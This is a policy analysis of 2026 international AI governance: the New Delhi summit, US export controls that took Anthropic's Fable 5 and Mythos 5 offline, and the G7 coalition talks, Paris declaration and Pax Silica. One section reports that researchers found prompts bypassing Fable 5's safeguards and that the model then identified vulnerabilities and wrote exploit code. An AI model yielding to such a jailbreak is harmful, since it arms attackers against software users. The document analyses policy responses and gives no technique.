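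Neither promise restricts what a company may build or release. The commitments that sixteen companies signed in Seoul at least addressed frontier safety. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complained that child safety, national security and loss of control "didn't make it to the official outcome" (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Fortune).

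The promise on languages deserves more credit than it got from people worried about safety. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, describe it as the first of its kind and the result of years of research and advocacy. DGA Group, in *AI Impact Summit Raises Indias Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), interprets it as covering safety tests too. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but grants it in Telugu, its safeguards don't work, and an English-only test will miss the fault. Because most users of the leading American platforms live abroad, the promise may be the summit's most useful contribution to safety, even though the hosts presented it as a matter of inclusion.

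### Why Washington signed

On February 20, Michael Kratsios told the summit that the United States totally rejects global governance of AI. The declaration came out the next day, and the United States was among its endorsers.

Part of the contradiction disappears because the declaration does not contain the word "governance" either, and it does not mention the United Nations. The signatories promise to respect national sovereignty, and everything they take note of is optional. The draft had been circulating for at least ten days when Kratsios spoke, so the American delegation very probably knew that it could reject global governance on Friday and sign on Saturday without contradicting itself.

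More broadly, Brookings cautiously suggests that the signature "might reveal some openness to voluntary and non-binding cooperation", while the administration continues to oppose binding rules and new international bodies. This is plausible, but it doesn't fit the rest of the record very well.

The Paris statement was also voluntary, yet the same US administration refused to sign it a year earlier, so voluntary status alone does not explain US support for the New Delhi Declaration. In New Delhi, Kratsios also criticised the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance for its "general atmosphere of fear", although the Dialogue cannot bind anyone. He warned countries against "purely symbolic" international efforts, but the declaration his government was about to endorse could fairly be described the same way.

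Washington does not always object to formal institutions. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) announces, among other measures, a new World Bank fund to help countries adopt AI. The US government's standards agency also announced work on shared technical standards for AI agents. CAISI, the American testing centre, still convenes an international network of safety institutes.

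The administration seems to care at least as much about a body's purpose as about whether its decisions are binding. It backs cooperation that spreads AI, preferably American AI, and is hostile to forums that focus on risk or might one day claim authority over developers. The New Delhi text was about spreading AI and created no such forum. It also suited Kratsios, who had come to promote American AI exports. He announced a National Champions Initiative, under which the Commerce Department will include partner countries' leading AI firms in the packages of chips, cloud services and models that America exports.

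The Americans may simply have wanted to please their hosts. India joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, that same week, which Nolan described as a significant warming of relations after a quarrel over India's purchases of Russian oil. Refusing to sign India's declaration the next day would have been awkward. The signature alone is not enough to distinguish this motive from the others.

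Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its earlier position. It had refused to sign the Paris text because it considered it too weak on global governance and national security. The New Delhi text contains nothing on global governance and only one vague sentence on security, yet Britain endorsed it. Perhaps ministers thought a text with so little in it could do no harm, or perhaps the American position had influenced their decision in Paris more than they admitted.

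### What India is after

Indian officials and analysts often describe the country's approach as a "third way" between the competing visions of the major AI powers. The phrase is vague, but the aims behind it are fairly concrete, and safety rules are not the top priority.

Computing power is India's first priority. India generates nearly 20% of the world's data but has only about 3% of its data-centre capacity, according to Singh and colleagues. The government plans to have 100,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, in its publicly backed pool by the end of 2026. A December 2025 white paper from the government's chief scientific adviser proposed treating computing power, datasets and models as public goods, much as India already treats its digital payment and identity systems.

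Private investors are supposed to fund most of the building. Vaishnaw said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. That looks optimistic, because the two largest pledges, both from Indian conglomerates, extend over much longer periods. Reliance promised $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035, which comes to about $50 billion in the first two years if spread evenly. Electricity and water may limit construction more than money does. Data-centre capacity is projected to grow from 1.5 gigawatts in 2025 to 9 gigawatts by 2030, and most existing centres are in the country's most water-stressed cities.

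Other governments have been slow to help India make shared access a principle. Only 25 countries and organisations endorsed the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which covers the sharing of basic resources. The declaration's other signatories just took note of it.

India also has to decide how much to rely on foreign suppliers. Kratsios defined real AI sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people", and told countries not to wait until they could build everything themselves. He has a point about cost, since hardly any country could build the whole chain from chips to models. But his definition doesn't address who can withdraw permission to use the technology. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, told the summit that every government and hospital needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". An Indian hospital that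 runs a licensed American model on its own servers might still lack that control, as the export controls of June would show.

India's approach so far is to depend on several suppliers and build selectively on top of their technology. Brookings calls this "managed interdependence" and cites India as a good example because India concentrates on public services in its 22 official languages rather than on a complete home-grown system. This is probably the best course open to a middle power. It spreads the risk of being cut off but doesn't remove it, and few suppliers offer the most capable models.

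At home, India regulates AI lightly and has no general AI law. The electronics ministry's November 2025 governance guidelines rely on existing laws and voluntary measures, with targeted changes where those fall short. The IndiaAI Safety Institute, announced in January 2025, is a network of universities and research bodies that can study dangerous models but has no power to keep them off the market.

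India's treatment of data centres shows the same preference. Singh and colleagues point out that a developer can build one in India without a comprehensive environmental assessment, and that the ministry's green guidelines for them carry no penalty. A government competing this hard for investment is reluctant to impose duties on investors. It would also find it difficult to demand that other countries adopt requirements it hasn't adopted itself.

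### A louder voice through BRICS

India wants developing countries to help write international rules. In 2026 it could argue for this both as host of the summit and as chair of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and newer members such as Iran, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates.

The BRICS foreign ministers' meeting in New Delhi in May produced little on AI. The ministers could not agree on a joint statement because of differences over the war in Iran, so India issued the *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026) instead. Its paragraph on AI congratulates India on the February summit, acknowledges China's annual AI conference in Shanghai and commits the ministers to carrying out an earlier leaders' statement on AI governance. In that statement, the BRICS leaders called for a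 global effort "with the United Nations at its core" and warned of a "legitimacy gap" in digital governance.

The leaders met in September and adopted a declaration by consensus. *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*, a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua, that Zhang (2026) edited for Guangming Online, has one sentence on AI. It says the leaders recognise AI's "immense opportunities" for growth, which repeats the ministers' wording from May almost exactly. Prime Minister Narendra Modi went further in his speech. The Pioneer's *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration as Modi seeks stronger Global South role* (2026) reports that he called for equal participation in setting international rules for AI and other critical technologies, and wanted developing countries to become a "rule shaper" rather than a "rule follower". He also proposed a ten-point roadmap for reforming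 global governance, which members are to finish before they meet in China in 2027.

A year of chairing BRICS seems to have produced some agreed language and an intention to draft a plan. The group was never likely to produce much more, since any member can block a declaration and the members disagree about much besides AI.

In February, India presided over a text that didn't mention the UN, governance, safety or risk, and the United States signed it. The May document, which India issued with China and Russia, mentions AI's "safety" and the need for "mitigating potential risks", and refers back to a leaders' statement that puts the UN at the centre. India can support both because neither obliges it to do anything. In practice, this is how it stays free to work with several blocs. The approach has served the country well, but it makes it hard for India's partners to tell what binding rules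 it would accept.

### Did the summit dilute safety?

Safety appears to be largely missing from the summit's official texts. Dawn reported criticism that the declaration was too generic to protect the public, and it contains little, if anything, that would do so. Participants still discussed safety at the summit, though this did not change what governments signed. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, presented the new edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of what general-purpose models can do and how to test them. Several groups held sessions on evaluation. Nolan quotes Brakel as saying that people discussed the dangers in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever".

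Defenders of the summit reply that rules made without most of the world's AI users will not work. Singh and colleagues argue that getting AI to people who lack it is a legitimate basis for global cooperation, and that governance should not be left to the countries that build frontier models. This argument has some merit, because governments that did not help make a rule have less reason to report incidents under it or to stop their citizens from downloading a model that breaks it. Those governments also have needs that the Bletchley agenda mostly left out.

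But this is an argument for including more countries when negotiating rules. The New Delhi summit had wider participation but no rules to negotiate, so it could not show whether including more countries makes rules last longer.

It's also doubtful that safety was left out because of developing countries. India and Brazil both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to catastrophic harm, and the BRICS paragraph in May mentions safety and risk. The more likely causes are India's choice of theme and the wish to get an American signature. No published record of the drafting establishes how much each mattered.

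Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, told Nolan it was a good sign that companies had made any commitments at all. He hoped these would lead to binding agreements between governments.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Singh and colleagues suggest that it use the summit to start talks on an international scientific institution, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, that would audit AI models independently. Testing a frontier model is expensive, and only large companies and a few state-backed institutes can do it. A shared institution would give poorer countries a testing capacity they lack and would also be a real safety measure, which makes it a better bargain than anything offered in New Delhi. It would need money and access to models that belong mostly to American companies.

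## The American export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026

The New Delhi Declaration left every government free to make its own rules for frontier models. The United States did so in June 2026, first with a voluntary offer to all developers and then, ten days later, with a binding order to Anthropic.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, after calling off a signing ceremony in May. Several technology executives had reportedly objected to the earlier draft, and the version he signed was narrower, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

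The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), introduces the term "covered frontier model". It gives several agencies 60 days to build a classified set of tests for models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold at which a model is covered. The director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, decides which models cross it after consulting other officials. The definition covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking.

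Under the voluntary framework that the agencies must also design, a developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before a limited release to other "trusted partners", whom the company and the government select together.

The order's disclaimer of a licensing requirement limits only what the section on frontier models authorises. A later clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, including some held by the Commerce Department, which runs American export controls.

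### From release to shutdown in three days

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report and contacted Anthropic on Friday, June 12.

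The two sides disagree about what happened next. A senior official told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026) that the company did not take the request to fix the problem seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. They also disagree about the release. A person close to the company told Reuters (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026) that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it, but an official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. Both accounts can be true if the request to pause came after the launch.

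At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The rule also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, because American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance.

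Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The letter gave no details. Anthropic said that officials had only verbally described a possible "jailbreak", a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also reported concern that a group in China might have gained access to Mythos.

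Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it was complying but disagreed that a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

### Whether access is an export

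Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it now needs a licence. He cited two powers. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second is a regulation on goods and technology that might reach military intelligence users in particular countries.

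Neither power fits the case well. The second concerns listed countries such as China and Russia, but Lutnick also applied it to Canadians and Indians. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds unprecedented. It also points out that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if the underlying technology is not transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests some legislators thought the power did not yet exist.

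Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis "novel and uncertain" for a related reason. Fable's users receive its answers but never see its trained parameters or code. The government's best reply is probably distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a huge number of those answers. But the export rules that restrict showing technology to foreigners inside the United States already exempt software in machine-readable form, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original program from it, so it would be strange to treat ordinary answers more strictly.

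On June 18, members of the House of Representatives asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process that the 2018 act requires (Rep. Liccardo's office's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Five days later, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The controls ended a week after that, before a court had ruled on whether the order was lawful, so the department can still claim the power to impose such controls.

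### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. According to InfoQ (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would return "as soon as possible".

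Lutnick made the first concession on June 26, exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule on Mythos 5. In practice, the partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On June 30, he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access to Mythos 5 for the remaining American and foreign partners in Glasswing.

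By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, at the cost of flagging more harmless programming requests. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also promised the government:

- earlier access to models and their safeguards for testing before release
- rapid warnings about serious jailbreaks
- staff and computing power for joint research
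- help in developing a common, voluntary standard for the industry

The binding order ended with a better filter and a set of voluntary promises. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce".

The government also restricted OpenAI, without sending a letter. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the administration's request. When Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, testified to a House committee in July, he was asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. He answered that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026). The June 2 framework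 is still formally voluntary, but a developer that declines to join now has to consider what happened to Anthropic.

### A rule that one government wrote

The June order was a guardrail because it limited who could use two frontier models. It took effect in every country without help from foreign courts or regulators, because Anthropic runs the models itself and can turn them off. No other country helped set the rule. Kessler told the committee that other American departments, such as the State Department, had not reviewed the letter either, and that the law did not require such a review.

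Although Britain is a close American ally, it had little influence. It could examine the models but could not stop their release or prevent their withdrawal. Its AI Security Institute was one of the few organisations to test both models before release. One member of the House of Lords said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. Asked whether the institute should have legal power to delay a dangerous model, the minister said that existing regulators were best placed to handle the risks. On the American controls, she said only that the government was "in touch" with Washington and monitoring events (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

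British officials spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for an exemption. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Insiders expected the president to lift the restriction for everyone rather than exempt particular countries, which is what happened.

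### The "kill switch"

European politicians and commentators began to call the American power to cut off access a "kill switch". Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that it showed "tech sovereignty was never abstract". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had been more measured two days after the order was announced, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that countries would be at fault if they failed to diversify (Bloomberg Government, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026).

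President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the G7 summit in Evian that week. Anthropic's Dario Amodei joined a call there for a US-led coalition, five days after the order. Macron said he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself (Newsday (2026)). He also explored giving Europeans access through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). He warned that Europeans would not buy American models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch" (DW, *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026)), and promised more money for French AI companies in case cooperation failed.

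The strength of the threat depends on how good the alternatives are. Clemens Fuest, head of Germany's ifo Institute for economic research, put Europe's share of global AI infrastructure at less than 5%. Britain is spending £1.6 billion on its own AI firms and hardware, but the minister in the Lords described the aim as "leverage" over parts of the supply chain, not a complete British system.

The immediate damage was probably small, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept running, though The Next Web reported that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had lost a tool they had built into their work. Cyber defenders who relied on Mythos lost more. Most of the alarm was about a future cutoff, when the model might have been running a hospital's systems for a year.

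### India's concern and the American assurance

India responded by starting work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure and asking Niti Aayog, the government's policy planning body, to find gaps in its existing plans, according to Free Press Journal's *Govt to double down on indigenous AI infra development*. The government also asked for access to the models.

Prime Minister Narendra Modi made the request at the G7 on June 17, in a speech published on his office's website, PMINDIA. He argued that no country can be secure in cyberspace unless all are, so access to frontier models should be "broad and inclusive". He then asked, more narrowly, that "democratic nations" have the models to protect their critical systems. He also proposed common standards and testing frameworks, citing the shared rules for aviation and shipping.

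India had brought China and Russia into a text on spreading AI at New Delhi, but in Evian Modi asked for access on grounds that would include India and exclude China. The request was well suited to Washington, though it is hard to reconcile with his later call, at the BRICS summit in September, for developing countries to have an equal voice.

India raised the matter again on the sidelines of the Pax Silica summit in Washington. On June 25, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's electronics ministry and leader of its delegation, told the South China Morning Post how the Americans had responded. He said there was an understanding that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off", and added, "I think that was an assurance." *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* (Seth, 2026) reported it as an assurance about future models.

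This was an Indian official's account of what American officials had said. Krishnan mentioned no written text, and nothing in his description suggests a legal duty. An oral understanding of this kind would not stop a commerce secretary from sending another letter.

The assurance covers access "once it is provided", so Washington could keep a new model from India without breaking its promise. That may be the more likely method in future, because Krishnan said the Americans were considering a review of models before release, and a government that has reviewed a model in advance has less need to recall it. Washington was not yet keeping even this limited promise when Krishnan spoke, because Fable 5 had been withdrawn from India and was still unavailable there.

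The assurance still has some value. If the United States cut India off again, it would break its word to a partner it had just recruited to Pax Silica, and Indian officials could say so publicly. But a hospital or bank could not rely on the assurance in a contract.

### Fast action or unreliable access

The administration says it found a serious danger and used the means it had. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Lawfare). He also denied any link to the company's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon, which had blacklisted it for refusing to let its models be used for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, 2026). Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the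 risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive.

The US government acted with impressive speed. It went from contacting the company to a worldwide shutdown within a day, and had a new safeguard in place in less than three weeks. No international body could have done anything similar. One member of the House of Lords defended the Americans, saying they had faced an urgent flaw and used the legislation available.

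It is much less clear that the model was dangerous enough to justify the order. Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but it is specific enough for others to check, whereas the administration published no technical evidence for its view. Anthropic also said that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

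An export control was also a strange tool for this danger, because a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. A safety rule would have applied to all users. Lutnick's order applied only to foreigners, and Americans lost access because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. Restricting foreigners makes more sense if officials were mainly worried about Chinese access to Mythos, but then it is hard to see why a better filter on Fable would have resolved the matter. The order also could not restrict Chinese developers. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued that Chinese systems with fewer guardrails would probably match Fable 5 within months.

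Cameron Kerry, a Brookings fellow, argued in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (July 1, 2026) that the embargo gave allies a reason not to buy American AI, even though the administration had a programme to persuade other countries to buy it. Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, made the same complaint in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). Kerry counted about 135 government-funded projects to build national AI capacity, spread across about 46 countries, and thought the embargo would encourage more.

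Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked details of American surveillance. President Obama reassured Americans that one programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people abroad. Foreign customers began looking for alternatives to American technology. The government later declassified documents and added safeguards for foreigners, but the distrust lasted. The EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Kerry saw the same mistake in the embargo, which he said "brands allies as adversaries".

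The Snowden comparison supports his point about trust better than his fear that American exports will suffer. More than a decade after Snowden, Europe still depends heavily on American technology, and most countries have no equivalent to the best American models. Allies may resent the kill switch and spend money on alternatives, but still buy American technology. They are less likely to accept American leadership on safety without written guarantees.

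Both readings of June are correct, because the power that let Washington act quickly also makes access unreliable. A better procedure could make access more reliable without giving up much speed. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objected that there were no published criteria or notice, and that the government did not have to disclose or prove its reasons. Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Kerry wanted Congress to create a regular system for reviewing models, and wanted the administration to work through the G7 and the network of safety institutes. Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on frontier releases, but he did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security".

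### Washington's position by autumn

Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that the administration had declined to release its AI security framework, and that prominent organisations on the left and right had written to ask for it. Foreign governments trying to predict another cut-off therefore could not read the rules that might lead to one.

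The Washington Examiner reported that on October 4 Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Choosing an intelligence official to lead it fits the June order, under which an intelligence agency decides which models count as frontier.

In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they do not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. This is more favourable to guardrails than the position Kratsios took in New Delhi, but the condition makes it hard for allies to plan. Washington would decide for itself how much of its lead to give up for a safeguard, and it could change that decision if a strong new Chinese model appeared.

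## The proposed US-led coalition and the Pax Silica group

On June 17, 2026, the last day of the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, about a dozen technology executives had a closed lunch with heads of government. Some of them argued there that Washington should lead an international effort on frontier AI. President Trump brought Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose letter had taken Anthropic's newest models offline five days earlier. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI attended, along with executives from smaller firms such as France's Mistral, Canada's Cohere and India's Sarvam AI.

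### What the executives proposed

Much of what the public knows about the lunch comes from three people who spoke anonymously to the American broadcaster CNBC. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* relays their accounts. Two of them said that Amodei and Hassabis had called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. One of those two and the third person said that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had agreed that the United States could lead it. Anthropic declined to comment, and neither Google DeepMind nor Carney's office responded immediately.

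Only one of these sources gives the details of Amodei's proposal. By that account, he wanted countries to cooperate on structured access to frontier models, in which chosen users or states can use a model under conditions without receiving the model itself. He also wanted trade in chips and critical components that excludes China, and joint work on the risks of AI in hacking, bioterrorism and intelligence. The part about China is easy to believe because Amodei has argued publicly for years that the United States should keep its best chips out of Chinese hands.

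Hassabis's position is better documented. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, quotes him by name in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). Hassabis said that "we need" a "U.S.-led standards body", ideally one that cooperates closely with other democracies. This is narrower than Amodei's plan, because a standards body could exist without any agreement on chips or on who may use which model.

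According to a briefing by OpenAI, Altman called for an international forum that "establishes globally accepted standards for testing", provides impartial analysis of what models can do and gives nations a place to cooperate. No leader was named in this description, and no country was excluded. After the lunch, however, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, described a US-led forum for "the different democratic countries", which is closer to what Hassabis wanted (Axios, *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*). A group of democracies can write testing standards, but they won't be "globally accepted" unless China accepts them too. OpenAI's two descriptions therefore leave it unclear whether China would have a place in the forum.

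Lehane also said that leaders from other countries acknowledged that the United States "certainly could play the lead role". His account gives the story about Carney some support, although Lehane works for a company that would gain from such an arrangement. Agreeing that the United States could lead is also a modest concession, consistent with Carney's call days earlier for countries to diversify their AI suppliers.

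The lunch produced no binding commitment, and several accounts described it as a conversation rather than a negotiation. Trump called the meeting "excellent" and said AI needed care, but added that "we're leading China". G7 leaders adopted nine declarations at the summit. According to Tanner and colleagues, the commitments on AI included protections for children, such as chatbots that adapt their language to a child's age.

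### Standards in return for access

Lehane gave the clearest account of what other countries would get from a coalition. He said creating standards would be a "pathway helping to ensure ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". At the time, no one in the room had access to Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

It is less clear what other countries would give in return. A testing standard mostly binds developers, and nearly all the relevant ones are American. Britain or India could agree to accept the coalition's test results instead of imposing its own requirements, which would suit the companies. Either could also promise to keep models and chips from reaching China, which would suit Washington, but neither promise would by itself make an American model safer.

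The executives did not publicly settle who would write the standards. The companies and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, would probably write the first drafts because they know the models best. Britain has a stronger claim to take part than most middle powers because its AI Security Institute tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before release. India has no comparable testing record and could easily be left to choose whether to adopt standards that others had written.

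Lehane did not say what would happen to a state that refused the standards. If continued access depends on adopting them, a state that refused would presumably lose access, or keep it without any assurance that it would last. The choice could be especially awkward for members of the European Union, because they already have a binding law of their own and could not simply replace it with a coalition's standard.

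A British promise to follow common standards would not have prevented the June export controls. Washington cut off Britain, Canada and India because of a weakness in an American company's safeguards, not anything those governments had done. To make the bargain worthwhile for its partners, the United States would have to accept a limit on its own power, such as a duty to give notice or publish its reasons before withdrawing a model from a state that had kept its commitments. Nothing in the public accounts of the lunch suggests that anyone offered such a limit.

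### Wheeler's case for enforcement

Wheeler thinks the G7 should accept the executives' offer but change it. He believes the companies mainly want to avoid different rules in different countries, and quotes Amodei urging governments to "resist the temptation to splinter". Nusca (2026), in *AI chiefs call for regulation collaboration at the G7 summit*, interprets the companies' motives similarly and notes that all three were happy to find stability while selling their products to G7 governments.

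Wheeler argues that purely technical standards would solve the companies' problem and let governments "appear to be doing something". He also wants standards for how companies behave, which could require AI companies to let outside developers connect to their systems, give others access to computing power and submit to audits. Companies, governments and civil society would develop these enforceable rules together, with governments overseeing the process.

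Wheeler's examples come from finance. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and countries that ignored them risked being blacklisted. He also cites the Basel Committee, which wrote the Basel III bank rules, and correctly notes that national regulators enforced them. He mistakenly says the G7 created the committee after the 2008 crisis, but central bankers founded it in 1974.

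The task force is the more encouraging precedent for a coalition. Its standards have force even though they are not a treaty, because banks are wary of dealing with a blacklisted country. It also started with a small group of mostly rich states and later admitted others, including China in 2007 and India in 2010. An AI coalition could try to grow the same way, but if it begins by shutting China out of the chip trade, as Amodei reportedly proposed, Beijing will have much less reason to join later.

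Enforcement on the Basel model would have to begin with the US government. National regulators can apply a shared rule only if they have the legal power to do so, and Executive Order 14409 expressly disclaims any licensing regime for frontier models. Congress would probably have to create a regulator before an international standard could stop an unsafe American release. Without a US regulator, enforcement would fall mainly on the countries that buy the models, even though the danger originates with the developers.

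Wheeler's plan might also be too broad. Many of his standards concern competition, and governments that agree about biological weapons may well disagree about who should get cheap computing power. Putting both questions before the same body could delay the rules on catastrophic risks.

### The follow-up in Paris

The lunch does not appear to have produced a US-led standards body by early December 2026. The clearest follow-up is a declaration that governments and companies, but not the United States, signed in Paris on November 9. The signatories cite the Évian meeting among the efforts that "laid the groundwork" for cooperation.

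The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. The governments are four G7 members (Britain, Canada, France and Japan) and Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. India did not sign. The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, Cohere and several others from the lunch. Google DeepMind is not listed, although Hassabis had been one of the main advocates of common standards in June.

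The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including hacking, chemical and biological weapons and loss of control. They agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format. Developers commit to disclosing known risks and to having a way to shut down models they control, even during training and internal use. This last promise is useful because the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July began during the companies' own tests.

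The text is much more specific about safety than the New Delhi Declaration, and it covers some of what the executives had asked for. But it leaves its signatories considerable discretion. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and governments will only explore whether a new mechanism for sharing information about incidents would help. The signatories set no deadline or penalty. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth. That criticism is fair, and by Wheeler's test the text is still a suggestion rather than a standard.

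Carney may have been willing in June to let the United States lead, but Canada signed without waiting for it to do so.

### What Pax Silica does

Pax Silica is an existing US-led coalition, set up by the State Department to secure technology supply chains. Its name combines *pax*, Latin for peace, with silica, the raw material of silicon chips. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched the group on December 12, 2025. According to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), he signed the founding declaration that day with representatives of Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

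Pax Silica covers critical minerals, energy, manufacturing, semiconductors and AI infrastructure. Its members want to depend less on a few suppliers, in practice largely China. In their non-binding founding declaration, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, they invoke Trump's wish for American leadership in "a new era of international economic diplomacy". They also support a "trusted ecosystem of AI developers and vendors", according to a copy the Lithuanian government published online.

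Ten more partners joined Pax Silica at a summit in Washington on June 25 and 26, 2026: the EU, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Panama, Costa Rica, Chile, Argentina, El Salvador and Kazakhstan. Tanner and colleagues put the total at 24 signatories, counting the EU as one. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* gives a larger total of 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan.

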